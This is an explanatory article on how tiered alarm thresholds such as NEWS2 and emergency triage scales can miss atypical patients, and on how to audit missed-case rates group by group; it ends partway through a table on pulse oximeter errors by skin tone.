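# Setting alarm thresholds so that escalation systems do not miss atypical cases

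## How tiered alarms work and how they can miss one group

An escalation system is a rule or model that scores cases and moves those above a threshold to a stronger level of response, or tier. The tiers might include more frequent checks, an urgent review and an emergency call. Hospitals run such systems on patients' vital signs, telephone triage services on callers' answers, and AI developers on the behaviour of their models.

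The natural way to set an alarm threshold is to look at past cases, most of which are typical. That threshold can fail for an atypical group of people or cases, whose signals relate to severity differently. A member of such a group can be gravely ill while every reading looks normal, so no alarm sounds.

Most of the published evidence comes from hospitals. A good example of a tiered alarm is the UK's National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a points system for spotting adults whose condition is getting worse. The first version appeared in 2012, and the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current one.

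### From vital signs to response

A nurse takes six measurements. Each adds 0 to 3 points to the patient's score, depending on how far it is from a healthy range, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The total score ranges from 0 to 20.

| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
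| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused or not alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Under NEWS2, a patient who breathes 22 times a minute scores 2 points. A pulse of 95, a systolic pressure of 105 and a temperature of 38.5°C add 1 point each, while full alertness and normal oxygen add none. No single reading is alarming, but the total of 5 reaches the key threshold. If the same patient were taking a drug that slowed the pulse to 80, the score would be 4 and the patient would stay in a lower tier, even though the illness was the same.

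At a NEWS2 score of 0, staff repeat the measurements at least every 12 hours. From 1 to 4, they repeat them every four to six hours, and a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate care. At 5 or 6, the nurse urgently calls a clinician trained in acute illness, and the checks become hourly. At 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills urgently assesses the patient, who usually moves to a unit with closer care. A score of 3 in any single sign triggers hourly checks and an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, whatever the total. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) added assessment deadlines of 60 minutes for a new score of 5 or 6 and 30 minutes for 7 or more.

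Until 2017, the single-sign trigger ranked equal to a total score of 5. The Royal College of Physicians downgraded it because an analysis of a large set of patient records found that escalating care whenever any one sign scored 3 would add 40% to the workload and only 3% to the detection of bad outcomes. That decision is reasonable for the average patient, but the trigger exists for patients whose illness shows in only one sign, and one cannot tell from the 3% figure whether the extra detections were spread evenly across all patients or came mostly from one kind.

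An early warning system consists of a score and the staff and rules that act on it. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 systematic reviews, considers the two separately. In emergency departments, the original NEWS ranked patients well. A randomly chosen patient who died within 24 hours had a higher score than one who did not about 88% of the time. It is much less certain that installing the whole system saves lives, because the trials and before-and-after studies have conflicting results. A system can fail because nobody answers an alarm or because the alarm never sounds, and an atypical group suffers mainly from the second failure.

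### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

In 2019 the National Health Service (NHS) made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in England's acute hospitals. In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) used nine months of records from a large Birmingham hospital to work out what the NEWS2 thresholds would do there. They took each patient's first score of the day and checked whether the patient died or was unexpectedly admitted to intensive care in the next 24 hours.

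That outcome stands in for a severe case, meaning one that needed the higher tier, whatever its score. It is an imperfect substitute because a patient whom the ward treated in time counts as not severe. Pankhurst and colleagues also excluded scores from patients with a decision against resuscitation, who accounted for most deaths outside intensive care. They counted patient-days, so someone who stayed a week can appear seven times, but readers learning the measures can safely picture each patient-day as one patient.

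Of 258,678 patient-days, 580 led to death or intensive care. The base rate was therefore 0.22%, or about 1 in 450. A threshold of 5 flagged 13,793 patient-days, including 268 of the 580 that led to death or intensive care. The other basic measures can be calculated from these four numbers.

- Sensitivity is the share of severe cases that the system flags: 268 of 580, or 46%.
- The missed-case rate is the rest: 312 of 580, or 54%.
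- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-severe cases that the system flags: 13,525 of 258,098, or 5.2%.
- The alarm rate is the share of all cases that the system flags: 13,793 of 258,678, or 5.3%. It sets the workload.

Undertriage means placing a severe case in too low a tier. It can happen at any threshold, and it includes cases that trigger too weak an alarm as well as those that trigger none. Suppose all 580 cases needed the emergency team, which is called at a score of 7. Only 153 scored that high, while 115 scored 5 or 6, enough for a weaker alarm, and 312 scored below 5, too low for an alarm. The last two groups add up to 427 undertriaged cases.

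Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another:

| Threshold | Patient-days flagged | Severe cases caught | Severe cases missed | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184,867 | 534 | 46 | 92% | 71% |
| 4 | 26,484 | 318 | 262 | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 13,793 | 268 | 312 | 46% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 3,824 | 153 | 427 | 26% | 1.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would catch 50 more severe cases but produce 12,691 more alarms, about 250 for each additional case. These figures count only the first scores of the day. Counting every score, Pankhurst and colleagues found that a threshold of 5 would produce about 38 alarms a day for every 100 patients. If each alarm took an hour to answer, the hospital would need nearly eight clinicians working full-time on alarms for every 100 occupied beds.

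As the top row of the table shows, even a threshold of 1 would miss 46 severe cases, because those patients scored 0, with every reading in the healthy band. No threshold on this score could separate them from the other patients who scored 0. Some of them may have got worse later in the day, so the 46 may not all be people whose illness failed to show in their vital signs.

The chance that an alarm signals a severe case depends on the base rate. At a threshold of 5, staff would assess 52 flagged patient-days to find one severe case, even though the false-alarm rate is only about 5%. If severe cases were ten times as common, and sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, they would assess about 6. The same alarm can therefore be much more useful for one group than for another with a lower base rate.

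### Two meanings of "calibration"

People use "calibration" to mean either setting a threshold, which is the score at which to act, or making scores readable as probabilities. When scores are calibrated in the second sense, about 10% of the cases scored 10%, for example, prove severe.

NEWS2 points are not probabilities, but the Birmingham counts show how a hospital could convert them. Of 6,541 patient-days that began with a score of exactly 5, 52 led to death or intensive care within 24 hours, a risk of about 0.8%. For a score of 7, the risk was about 2.8%. A hospital that printed those percentages on its charts would have a calibrated score, but no threshold until it decided whether a 0.8% risk is enough to call a doctor. A hospital that acts at 5 has made that decision, perhaps without seeing the percentage. It is safest to use "calibrated" only for scores that work as probabilities, and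 to call choosing when to act "setting a threshold", although the past cases used to set a threshold are commonly called "calibration data".

A risk score can be calibrated across all cases and still be wrong for one group. Suppose 1,000 cases score 10% and 100 of them prove severe, so the score is calibrated overall. If 70 of the severe cases were among 900 typical cases and the other 30 were among 100 atypical cases, the true risk was about 8% for the typical cases and 30% for the atypical ones.

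### How a good overall figure hides a bad one

Overall sensitivity can also be high when a system misses most atypical cases. If a system catches 90% of 450 typical severe cases (405) and 40% of 50 atypical ones (20), it catches 425 of 500, an overall sensitivity of 85%.

The system misses 10% of severe cases in typical patients and 60% in atypical ones. Atypical patients make up a tenth of the severe cases but account for 30 of the 75 misses. A manager who sees only the overall detection rate of 85% has little reason to worry about this group.

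The overall figure is a weighted average, and the weights are each group's share of the severe cases:

overall sensitivity = (450/500) × typical sensitivity + (50/500) × atypical sensitivity

If the system missed every one of the 50 atypical cases, overall sensitivity would still be 81%. One percentage point gained among typical cases raises overall sensitivity as much as nine points gained among atypical ones. A change that raises typical sensitivity from 90% to 92% but lowers atypical sensitivity from 40% to 30% would therefore improve the overall figure, because the system would catch 429 cases instead of 425.

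### Whom NEWS2 leaves out

The Royal College of Physicians, which developed NEWS2, tells staff not to use it for children under 16 or during pregnancy, because young age and pregnancy can both change how the body responds to acute illness. The college also advises caution with spinal cord injury, especially paralysis of all four limbs or paralysis from high in the trunk. These injuries disturb the nerves that regulate pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and the resulting swings can make the score more or less sensitive.

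Guidance on using NEWS2 in pregnancy is inconsistent. An answer to a user's question in the same document permits it up to 20 weeks, but *Suspected sepsis*, a flowchart from NICE, England's clinical guideline body, limits it to people who are not pregnant and have not recently been. Pregnant women have a separate maternity score, and NEWS2 includes a second oxygen scale for patients whose breathing failure leaves too much carbon dioxide in the blood.

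For most other differences between people, the designers kept a single scale. They considered adding points for age but found the evidence unconvincing, and they saw no sign that sex, ethnicity or obesity had much influence on earlier scores. According to *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025), they reasoned that one score understood by staff on every ward and ambulance should do more good than many scores that each work slightly better for some patients. The paper also lists drawbacks, including false alarms for people whose normal readings are unusual and a need for better accuracy in patients over 85. A single scale is reasonable where groups differ a little, but it looks much worse if one group's missed-case rate is six times another's.

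For unusual patients, the system relies on clinicians' judgement. The Royal College of Physicians' 2020 guidance lets clinicians set a different threshold for an individual after assessing them, and NICE's *Evaluating risk* tells them to interpret the score in light of the patient's underlying physiology and other illnesses. TEWV's *Procedure for Using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2025), from a mental health trust in northern England, also tells staff to consider what is normal for the patient. Concern about a patient always overrides a low score. These safeguards depend on someone at the bedside already knowing that the patient is unusual, or already being worried. A patient who scores 0 may wait 12 hours for the next set of measurements.

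## Measuring missed cases group by group

To find out whether its alarms fail one group, a hospital has to work out that group's missed-case rate separately. The missed cases are hard to count, though, because a patient who sets off no alarm usually gets no closer look. An audit takes four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that marks a case as severe and that the alarm does not itself bring about.
2. Search for that outcome among unflagged cases as thoroughly as among flagged ones.
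3. Compare the groups' missed-case rates at the same alarm rate.
4. Put an interval around each rate, calculated from the number of severe cases in the group.

Older emergency patients are a good example because serious illness often leaves their vital signs normal, and researchers in several countries have studied them. LaMantia, Stewart and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive Value of Initial Triage Vital Signs for Critically Ill Older Adults*, examined all 4,873 visits that people aged 75 and over made to a North Carolina emergency department in 2007. They counted 244 visits as severe because the patient went to intensive care (228) or died in the department (16). They classed a vital sign as abnormal if it fell outside a conventional range, such as a pulse of 60 to 100 or a systolic pressure of 100 to 200. Among severe cases where staff had recorded all five signs on arrival, 73% had at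 least one abnormal reading and 27% had none.

### An outcome the alarm does not create

LaMantia and colleagues chose intensive care admission and death as outcomes because both are concrete events that they thought unlikely to be biased. Admissions are easy to count, but doctors decide whom to admit partly by looking at vital signs, so an abnormal reading helps to cause the outcome used to test it. Gravely ill patients with normal readings are less likely to be admitted, and if they aren't admitted, an audit that counts only admissions will leave them out of the severe cases.

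Suppose 100 patients are severely ill and the alarm flags 60 of them. Intensive care admits 54 of those 60 but only 12 of the 40 the alarm missed. An auditor who defines "severe" as admission to intensive care finds 66 severe cases, 54 of them flagged, and reports a sensitivity of 82% when the true sensitivity is 60%.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *The association between vital signs and clinical outcomes in emergency department patients*, Candel, Duijzer and colleagues (2022) analysed 101,416 visits to three Dutch hospitals. The odds of death rose once mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) fell below 70 mmHg, but the odds of admission to intensive or medium care rose only below 60. They suggest that pressures between 60 and 70 mmHg are less likely to prompt doctors to admit patients, some of whom may have dangerously low pressure that goes unrecognised.

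In the same data, as vital signs worsened, the predicted risk of death rose more in older patients, while for several signs the predicted chance of admission to intensive or medium care rose more in younger ones. Some older patients decline intensive care or would gain little from it, so this is not necessarily bad medicine, but an audit based on admissions will tend to undercount severe illness among them. Because 228 of the 244 severe cases in North Carolina were admissions, the share of severely ill older patients with normal readings may well be higher than 27%. It could also be lower, if some patients with normal readings went to intensive care only for observation.

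Death as an outcome has the opposite weakness. Patients saved by a timely alarm do not count as severe, so sensitivity looks too low. The choice of outcome can also change which system seems better. *Manchester Triage System*, a review of a widely used scale for sorting emergency patients by urgency, describes a comparison of that scale with NEWS in 27,238 patients. NEWS better predicted death within 30 days, but the Manchester scale better predicted admission, intensive care and the need for life-saving treatment.

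An auditor can use both admission to intensive care and death as outcomes. Admission tends to overstate an alarm's sensitivity and death tends to understate it, so if the alarm performs worse for a group on both, the choice of outcome is less likely to explain the difference.

### Severe cases among the unflagged

Hospitals seldom check unflagged patients because there are many of them, nearly all are fine, most have gone home, and each review takes a clinician's time. If the alarm also determines who gets the tests that reveal severe illness, missed cases stay hidden and the alarm appears to work, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

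Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases avoids this problem. Suppose a hospital flagged 150 severe cases among its older patients and left 10,000 older patients unflagged. Complaints and return visits revealed 10 missed cases, which suggests a sensitivity of 150 out of 160, or 94%. Clinicians then review 500 randomly chosen unflagged patients and find 5 severe cases. At that 1% rate, the hospital probably missed about 100 severe cases in total, so its sensitivity was nearer 60%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 82%, but it is far more informative than the 94%.

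Tracking every patient's survival is cheaper, if a region links its records. Erwander, Agvall and Ivarsson (2025), in *The role of vital signs in predicting mortality risk in elderly patients*, did this for 25,450 emergency visits by people aged 65 and over in Sweden. They counted deaths within seven days, whether or not the hospital had admitted the patient. Of the 483 people who died, 50 had never been admitted, so an audit of inpatient records would have missed them.

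Missing readings can also hide cases. Candel's thesis, *Risk stratification in emergency medicine* (2024), shows that the Dutch study left out 47,412 of 148,828 adult visits because nobody had recorded any vital signs. Many of these patients had minor injuries. Nurses also often recorded the breathing rate only when they already thought someone was critically ill. Auditors most need to find the patients whose illness aroused no suspicion, but those patients are also the most likely to have incomplete records.

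The most thorough approach is to judge every case again afterwards. A hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, did this routinely. Its nurses rated arriving patients on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. At the end of each visit, the treating physician, who knew what had happened, entered a second rating. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) compared the two ratings for 96,071 visits, after merging the five levels into three tiers. By its percentages, nurses undertriaged about 8,500 visits. Of the visits that physicians put in the top tier, nurses had put at least one in seven in a lower tier.

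However, the physicians' ratings are not fully independent of the nurses', because the scale depends partly on how many tests and treatments a patient receives, and patients rated as urgent by nurses tend to receive more. The study also covers only one hospital, where nurses are well trained, and Hinson and colleagues expect more errors where training is weaker.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

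Hinson and colleagues found more undertriage among older patients. Among patients whom nurses had put in the middle tier, those aged 70 and over had 1.5 times the odds of belonging in the top tier, compared with those aged 18 to 29. Among patients put in the lowest tier, the older group had 2.2 times the odds of belonging in a higher tier. These figures cannot show whether nurses miss a larger share of severe cases in older people.

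This is because the odds describe only patients whom nurses had placed in a given tier, whereas the missed-case rate describes all severe cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 young patients and 100 of 1,000 old patients are severely ill. In each group, an alarm misses 20% of severe cases and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 10 | 100 |
| Missed severe cases | 2 | 20 |
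| Missed-case rate | 20% | 20% |
| All unflagged patients | 893 | 830 |
| Share of unflagged patients who are severely ill | 0.2% | 2.4% |

An unflagged older patient is about eleven times as likely to be severely ill as an unflagged younger one, although the alarm works equally well in both groups. A higher base rate would also make older patients less likely to be overtriaged, which Hinson and colleagues found. Their results fit a higher base rate, a tendency to underestimate how ill older patients are, or both.

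The same caution applies to figures on deaths. RETTS is a triage scale common in Sweden. According to *Age is associated with increased mortality in the RETTS-A triage scale*, the oldest patients in its lowest tier were 16 times as likely to die within a week as the youngest. The paper also cites a study of the Manchester scale in which 1.7% of older patients in the "green" tier died, against 0.1% of younger ones. These differences matter a great deal to anyone deciding how long an older person can safely wait, but they can't be used to work out what share of the deaths each scale missed.

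Rates based on all visits can mislead in the other direction, by making missed severe cases look rare. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023) used health records from more than 5 million visits to Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California to decide afterwards which level each visit should have had. Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity* puts undertriage at 3%. If one visit in ten were severe, 3% of all visits would equal 30% of the severe ones.

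In a smaller study of older patients, *Accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index Triage Instrument*, Platts-Mills (2010) started from those who had received an immediate life-saving treatment, which is the right denominator for a miss rate, and found that the index had identified fewer than half of them. An expert nurse re-rated 50 cases and disagreed with the triage nurse on 17, of which 13 were undertriaged. Some of the misses may therefore have come from nurses not following the scale, which a new threshold would not fix.

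In Basel, Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2012) had two experts independently review nurses' triage of patients aged 65 and over. They found undertriage in 117 of 519 cases, according to Relias Media's *Undertriaged Elders Might Appear Ignored in Chart*, and 13 of those patients went on to need life-saving treatment. The study had no younger group for comparison.

### Comparing at the same alarm rate

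Any alarm can reach a low missed-case rate by flagging nearly everyone. The normal ranges that LaMantia and colleagues used missed 27% of severe cases, while NEWS2 at a threshold of 5 missed 54% in Birmingham. But those ranges would have flagged about 51% of visits, compared with an alarm rate of 5.3% in Birmingham, because half of the older patients who were not severely ill also had at least one abnormal vital sign. Flagging 51% of visits at random would have caught about 51% of the severe cases. The vital signs caught 73%, which is 22 percentage points more.

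The best recent evidence on very old patients is more favourable. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) tested five scores on 50,645 patients at a hospital in Rome, of whom 1,233 died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. They judged the accuracy of all five acceptable. NEWS gave a severe case a higher score than a non-severe one about 78% of the time. A review found 88% for emergency patients in general, but it counted only deaths, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Four of the scores became worse at separating severe from non-severe cases as age increased, especially beyond 90.

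Even a score that ranks patients acceptably misses many cases at any workable threshold. The counts below are calculated from the sensitivities and false-alarm rates in the Rome study. REMS, the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score, gives points for age as well as vital signs.

| Score and threshold | Alarm rate | Severe cases caught | Missed-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, lower threshold | 31% | 887 of 1,233 | 28% |
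| NEWS, higher threshold | 10% | 512 of 1,233 | 58% |
| NEWS2, higher threshold | 6.0% | 346 of 1,233 | 72% |
| REMS, higher threshold | 5.4% | 418 of 1,233 | 66% |

NEWS2 ranked patients slightly better than REMS over the whole range of scores, but at these thresholds REMS caught 72 more severe cases with about 320 fewer alarms. NEWS and REMS are harder to compare at the higher thresholds, because NEWS caught more cases but raised nearly twice as many alarms. The spread of scores gives a rough idea of how many cases the usual NEWS2 threshold of 5 would miss, since at least a quarter of the patients who died or entered intensive care scored 3 or less on arrival.

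Covino and colleagues left out patients who died or needed intensive care within the first hour. Many of them would probably have scored high, so leaving them out makes the scores look less sensitive. The study also lost 30,064 of 93,306 patients because their 24-hour follow-up was incomplete. If many of them had gone home with low scores and some then died, the scores would look more sensitive than they are, so the net effect is unclear.

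Finding out whether age itself makes the alarm perform worse requires a comparison with younger patients from the same hospitals. *Risk assessment models for potential use in the emergency department*, a Danish study, found that breathing rate predicted early death less well in older patients than in middle-aged ones, but the overall triage categories did equally well in both groups. In *Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients*, the scale ranked patients by their chance of admission almost as well at 65 and over (74%) as at 18 to 64 (76%). Older patients' vital signs seem less informative, but triage that also considers the patient's complaint may largely compensate. Both studies averaged over every possible threshold, so neither gives the missed-case rate at the threshold a hospital uses.

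To help tell whether a gap in missed cases comes from the threshold or the score, an auditor can report each group's alarm rate and missed-case rate at the current threshold, then flag the same share of each group, such as the highest-scoring 10%. If the gap disappears, the score works about equally well in both groups and the common threshold was the problem. If the gap remains, the score may be weaker in one group. Base rates can distort this test, because if 20% of a group is severely ill, flagging 10% must miss at least half of the severe cases. Where base rates differ a lot, it is better to repeat the comparison at the same false-alarm rate.

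### How many severe cases are enough

An audit that finds no missed cases in a group may simply have looked at too few. Suppose a group had 20 severe cases and the alarm caught them all. If the true missed-case rate were *p*, the chance of catching all 20 would be (1 − *p*)^20. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%:

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

A system that catches all 20 severe cases in an audit could still be missing about one in seven severe cases overall. This figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of severe cases approximates it (here 15%). The audit needs 59 severe cases without a miss to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

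When there are some misses, a two-sided interval shows how uncertain the rate is. All three groups below have an observed missed-case rate of 10%:

| Missed | Severe cases | 95% interval for the missed-case rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1% to 32% |
| 10 | 100 | 5% to 18% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

The table leaves out group size because patients who are not severely ill add nothing to an estimate of how many severe cases the alarm misses. A group of 500 people with 100 severe cases gives a more precise estimate than a group of 100,000 with 20. In North Carolina, 3,848 visits had a full set of vital signs, but at most 168 of those were severe. The interval for sensitivity was therefore wide, from 66% to 81%, which corresponds to a missed-case rate between 19% and 34%.

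Comparing two groups takes more cases still. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of how well audits of medical risk models work, use a standard formula for the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of severe cases in the smaller group and *p* is an assumed rate of 0.3. With 9 severe cases, the audit could reliably detect only a gap of 60 percentage points or more. It would need about 80 severe cases to detect a gap of 20 points and about 330 to detect a gap of 10.

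Repeat visits reduce precision further, because two visits by the same person are not independent evidence. LaMantia and colleagues allowed for this in their intervals. Covino and colleagues treated each visit as a separate observation but expected the effect to be small.

### Audits that fail without any sign

Roy and colleagues built KAISEN to find out when an audit stops working. They generated 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases and built in known differences between social groups, so they could check the audit's findings against those differences. Because all the data are synthetic, the results are evidence about the audit procedure, not about any gap among real patients.

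One part of the audit tests why a model treats a group differently. It replaces the values of features that might stand in for group membership with those of a reference group, then measures how much the model's risk scores change. A large change suggests that the model relies on misleading features. Another part checks for errors in the recorded outcomes. The procedure was correct in all 144 cases when Roy and colleagues gave it the right features and a single cause to find.

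When the procedure was then given unrelated features, it never identified the model as the problem, although the model was at fault in all 48 runs. In 36 runs it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it attributed the problem to faulty outcome records, which would mislead investigators. Nothing in the output distinguished these results from a correct finding that the model was sound. A hospital could make the same mistake by checking whether its alarm depends on age when the real problem is a heart drug that many older patients take.

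Small samples can also hide differences between groups. Between age groups, the largest gap in sensitivity or false-alarm rate averaged 11 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 severe cases, too few to reliably detect a gap below 33 points. Reporting "no significant difference by age" would therefore have been accurate but misleading.

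Roy and colleagues recommend printing three things beside every result: the number of severe cases in the smallest group, the smallest gap the audit could detect, and the features it examined. A hospital could also test its audit by copying its records, marking a known share of one group's caught cases as missed, and running the audit on the copy. If the audit does not detect the gap this creates, then finding no gap in the real records is very weak evidence that none exists.

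## Why dangerous cases can give normal readings

An audit can show that an alarm misses severe cases more often in one group than in another, but the right fix depends on why those patients' readings looked normal. The five common causes are that a person's healthy readings may be unusual, the body may react weakly to illness, the sensor may be wrong, the measurement may track severity poorly, or the illness may show only in a sign that the alarm rule doesn't include. Moving the threshold helps with only some of these.

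### An unusual baseline

A patient whose systolic pressure is usually 160 mmHg may arrive at hospital with a pressure of 112. That is a fall of 48 mmHg, or 30%, but NEWS2 gives no points for any pressure from 111 to 219. This patient would get a first point only at 110, after a fall of 50. Someone whose usual pressure is 120 gets the same point after a fall of 10, and a healthy person whose usual pressure is 100 scores 2 points without any fall.

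Some medical definitions take the patient's baseline into account. *Early rehabilitation in sepsis*, a clinical trial protocol, lists older criteria for septic shock, in which an infection makes the circulation fail even after the patient has received enough fluid. The usual sign is a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg or a fall of more than 40 mmHg from the patient's baseline. A fall from 160 to 112 meets the second criterion, even though 112 is above 90.

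A simple model shows how much a personal baseline can help. Suppose healthy people's usual pressures vary with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, each person's pressure varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10, and a severe illness lowers anyone's pressure by 40. A nurse who sees only today's reading faces both kinds of variation:

√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22 mmHg

A nurse who subtracts one earlier healthy reading removes the differences between people and is left with the day-to-day variation in two readings:

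√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 mmHg

If both nurses set their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, the first catches about 56% of severe cases and the second about 88%. No fixed threshold on today's reading can match the second nurse's result, because the earlier reading contains information that today's does not.

The earlier reading can be hard to get. An emergency department may have no record of a new patient, and a reading from a previous illness would be misleading. When there is no record, staff can use what is normal for the patient's group. Su, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Revising Vital Signs Criteria for Accurate Triage of Older Adults*, cite a five-year review in which the trend in older patients' risk of death changed at a systolic pressure of 110. At their own hospital in Taiwan, more than 10% of older patients with a pressure below 100 died in hospital or went straight to intensive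 care.

Those figures support a higher blood-pressure threshold for older people, but this would be a rough substitute for a personal baseline. A threshold of 110 still misses a patient whose pressure has fallen from 160 to 112, and it flags a healthy 70-year-old whose pressure is always 105.

### A weak response to illness

Many vital signs measure the body's reaction to an illness rather than the damage itself. Adrenaline makes the heart beat faster, but beta-blockers block this effect, so a patient taking one may have a pulse of 70 when well and 80 when gravely ill. Ageing also weakens some reactions. Su and colleagues note that older people tend to have a lower body temperature and often develop no fever. Comparing such patients with their own baseline helps less, because their readings hardly change.

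Sepsis, in which the reaction to an infection damages the body's organs, is the best-measured example. For years, the consensus definition of severe sepsis required an infection, organ failure and at least two of these four signs of inflammation, known as the SIRS criteria:

- a pulse above 90
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
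- an abnormally high or low white blood cell count

*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis* (Kaukonen et al., 2015) tested that threshold on records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Of 109,663 patients with an infection and organ failure, 13,278 (12.1%) had fewer than two of the signs. These patients were still in serious danger. In the last year of the 14-year study, 9.3% of them died, compared with 18.3% of patients with two or more signs.

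After adjustment for other differences, each additional sign raised the odds of death by about 13%, with no larger increase at the second. At that rate, the odds of death for a patient with all four signs are only about 1.6 times those for a patient with none, so the count is a weak guide to danger at any threshold.

The data cover only patients who reached intensive care, so more than one in eight of all patients with severe sepsis may show fewer than two signs.

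*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3* (2019), a smaller study that used a newer definition of sepsis, found that a similar share of patients, 93 of 631, had fewer than two signs. Seventy-seven of them had one sign and 16 had none. A hospital that lowered the threshold from two signs to one would catch the 77, but it would also trigger an alarm for every emergency department visitor whose pulse was 95 from anxiety. Catching the other 16 would require a threshold of zero, which would flag every patient.

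A dangerous illness can leave some vital signs normal while others are abnormal. The immune response causes fever, and kidney transplant recipients take drugs that suppress that response. *Mortality Predictors in Renal Transplant Recipients with Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes 190 such patients, of whom 73 died. Only 24% had a fever, but 68% had a fast pulse and 75% were breathing fast. An alarm for transplant patients should therefore give little weight to a normal temperature and more to the breathing rate. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the drugs contributed to the low rate of fever.

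When a response is weak but still present, a different threshold can help. Su and colleagues tried this for older patients on Taiwan's five-level triage scale, where level 1 is the most urgent. Using 78,524 visits by people aged 65 and over, they calculated how often patients in each range of each vital sign died in hospital or went straight to intensive care. Ranges with a rate of 20% or more generally went into level 1, and those with roughly 10% to 20% into level 2. The systolic blood pressure threshold rose from 70 to 80 for level 1 and from 90 to 100 for level 2. A pulse of 120 to 140 now counted as level 2.

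The new rules moved about 10% of older patients up to level 1 or 2. When Su and colleagues tested the rules on records from other hospitals, the chance that a severe case ranked above a non-severe one rose from 62% to 76% in one set of hospitals and from 59% to 71% in another. This is good evidence that the old cut points suited older people badly, but weaker evidence that fewer severe cases would go unnoticed, because the study does not report a missed-case rate and the rate of severe cases in levels 3 to 5 hardly changed. Counting intensive care admissions as severe also makes any rule based on vital signs look better.

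Another approach is to add points for age. *One Score Fits All?* (Maccauro, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 studies of warning scores in older emergency patients, describes a study of 50,448 people in which NEWS underestimated the risk of death in those over 80. Adding age to the score corrected this and improved its ranking of patients from 82% to 86%. Age points work much like a lower threshold for the oldest patients, but they do not help a nurse tell which of two 85-year-olds with normal readings is dying.

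When patients show no visible response to an illness, staff need a sign that the illness still affects. One candidate is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In a study of 455 older patients that Maccauro and colleagues review, adding lactate to NEWS improved its ranking of who would die only from 69% to 71%, well within the margin of error. A new signal may be necessary for these patients, but a hospital should test whether it detects them before relying on it.

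### A sensor that errs for one group

Sometimes the body responds normally but the instrument measures it incorrectly. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Oxygenated blood absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from deoxygenated blood, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation from the ratio. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, which interferes with the estimate.

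*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) describes an experiment on live pigs. In pigmented skin, the absorption of red light changed less as the blood lost oxygen, so the oximeter's output changed less too. An oximeter with this fault will understate a dangerous fall in oxygen.

Doctors can check an oximeter by measuring the oxygen in blood from an artery. At the University of Michigan Hospital, researchers compared the two measurements in patients who were receiving oxygen between January and July 2020. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 99 of 2,778 measurements from White patients (3.6%) and 88 of 749 from Black patients (11.7%). In data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 6.2% for White patients and 17.0% for Black patients. A patient whose true saturation is below 88% should get 3 points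 for saturation on NEWS2, but gets none if the oximeter reads 96%.

These percentages are shares of reassuring readings, not missed-case rates, so different base rates could explain part of the gap. Race is also a crude substitute for skin colour.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), a recent English study, avoids both problems. It tested five fingertip models that the NHS had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. The home patients' readings fed into a tiered alarm, in which 94% or less meant seeking medical help and 92% or less meant going to an emergency department. The researchers recruited 903 intensive care patients, measured their skin colour with an instrument, and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with measurements from arterial blood.

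At the same true saturation, the oximeters read on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. The effect on missed cases was much larger. Among measurements where the true saturation was 92% or less, the share with a reassuring reading above 94% was:

| | Best of the five models | Worst of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 1.2% | 26.9% |
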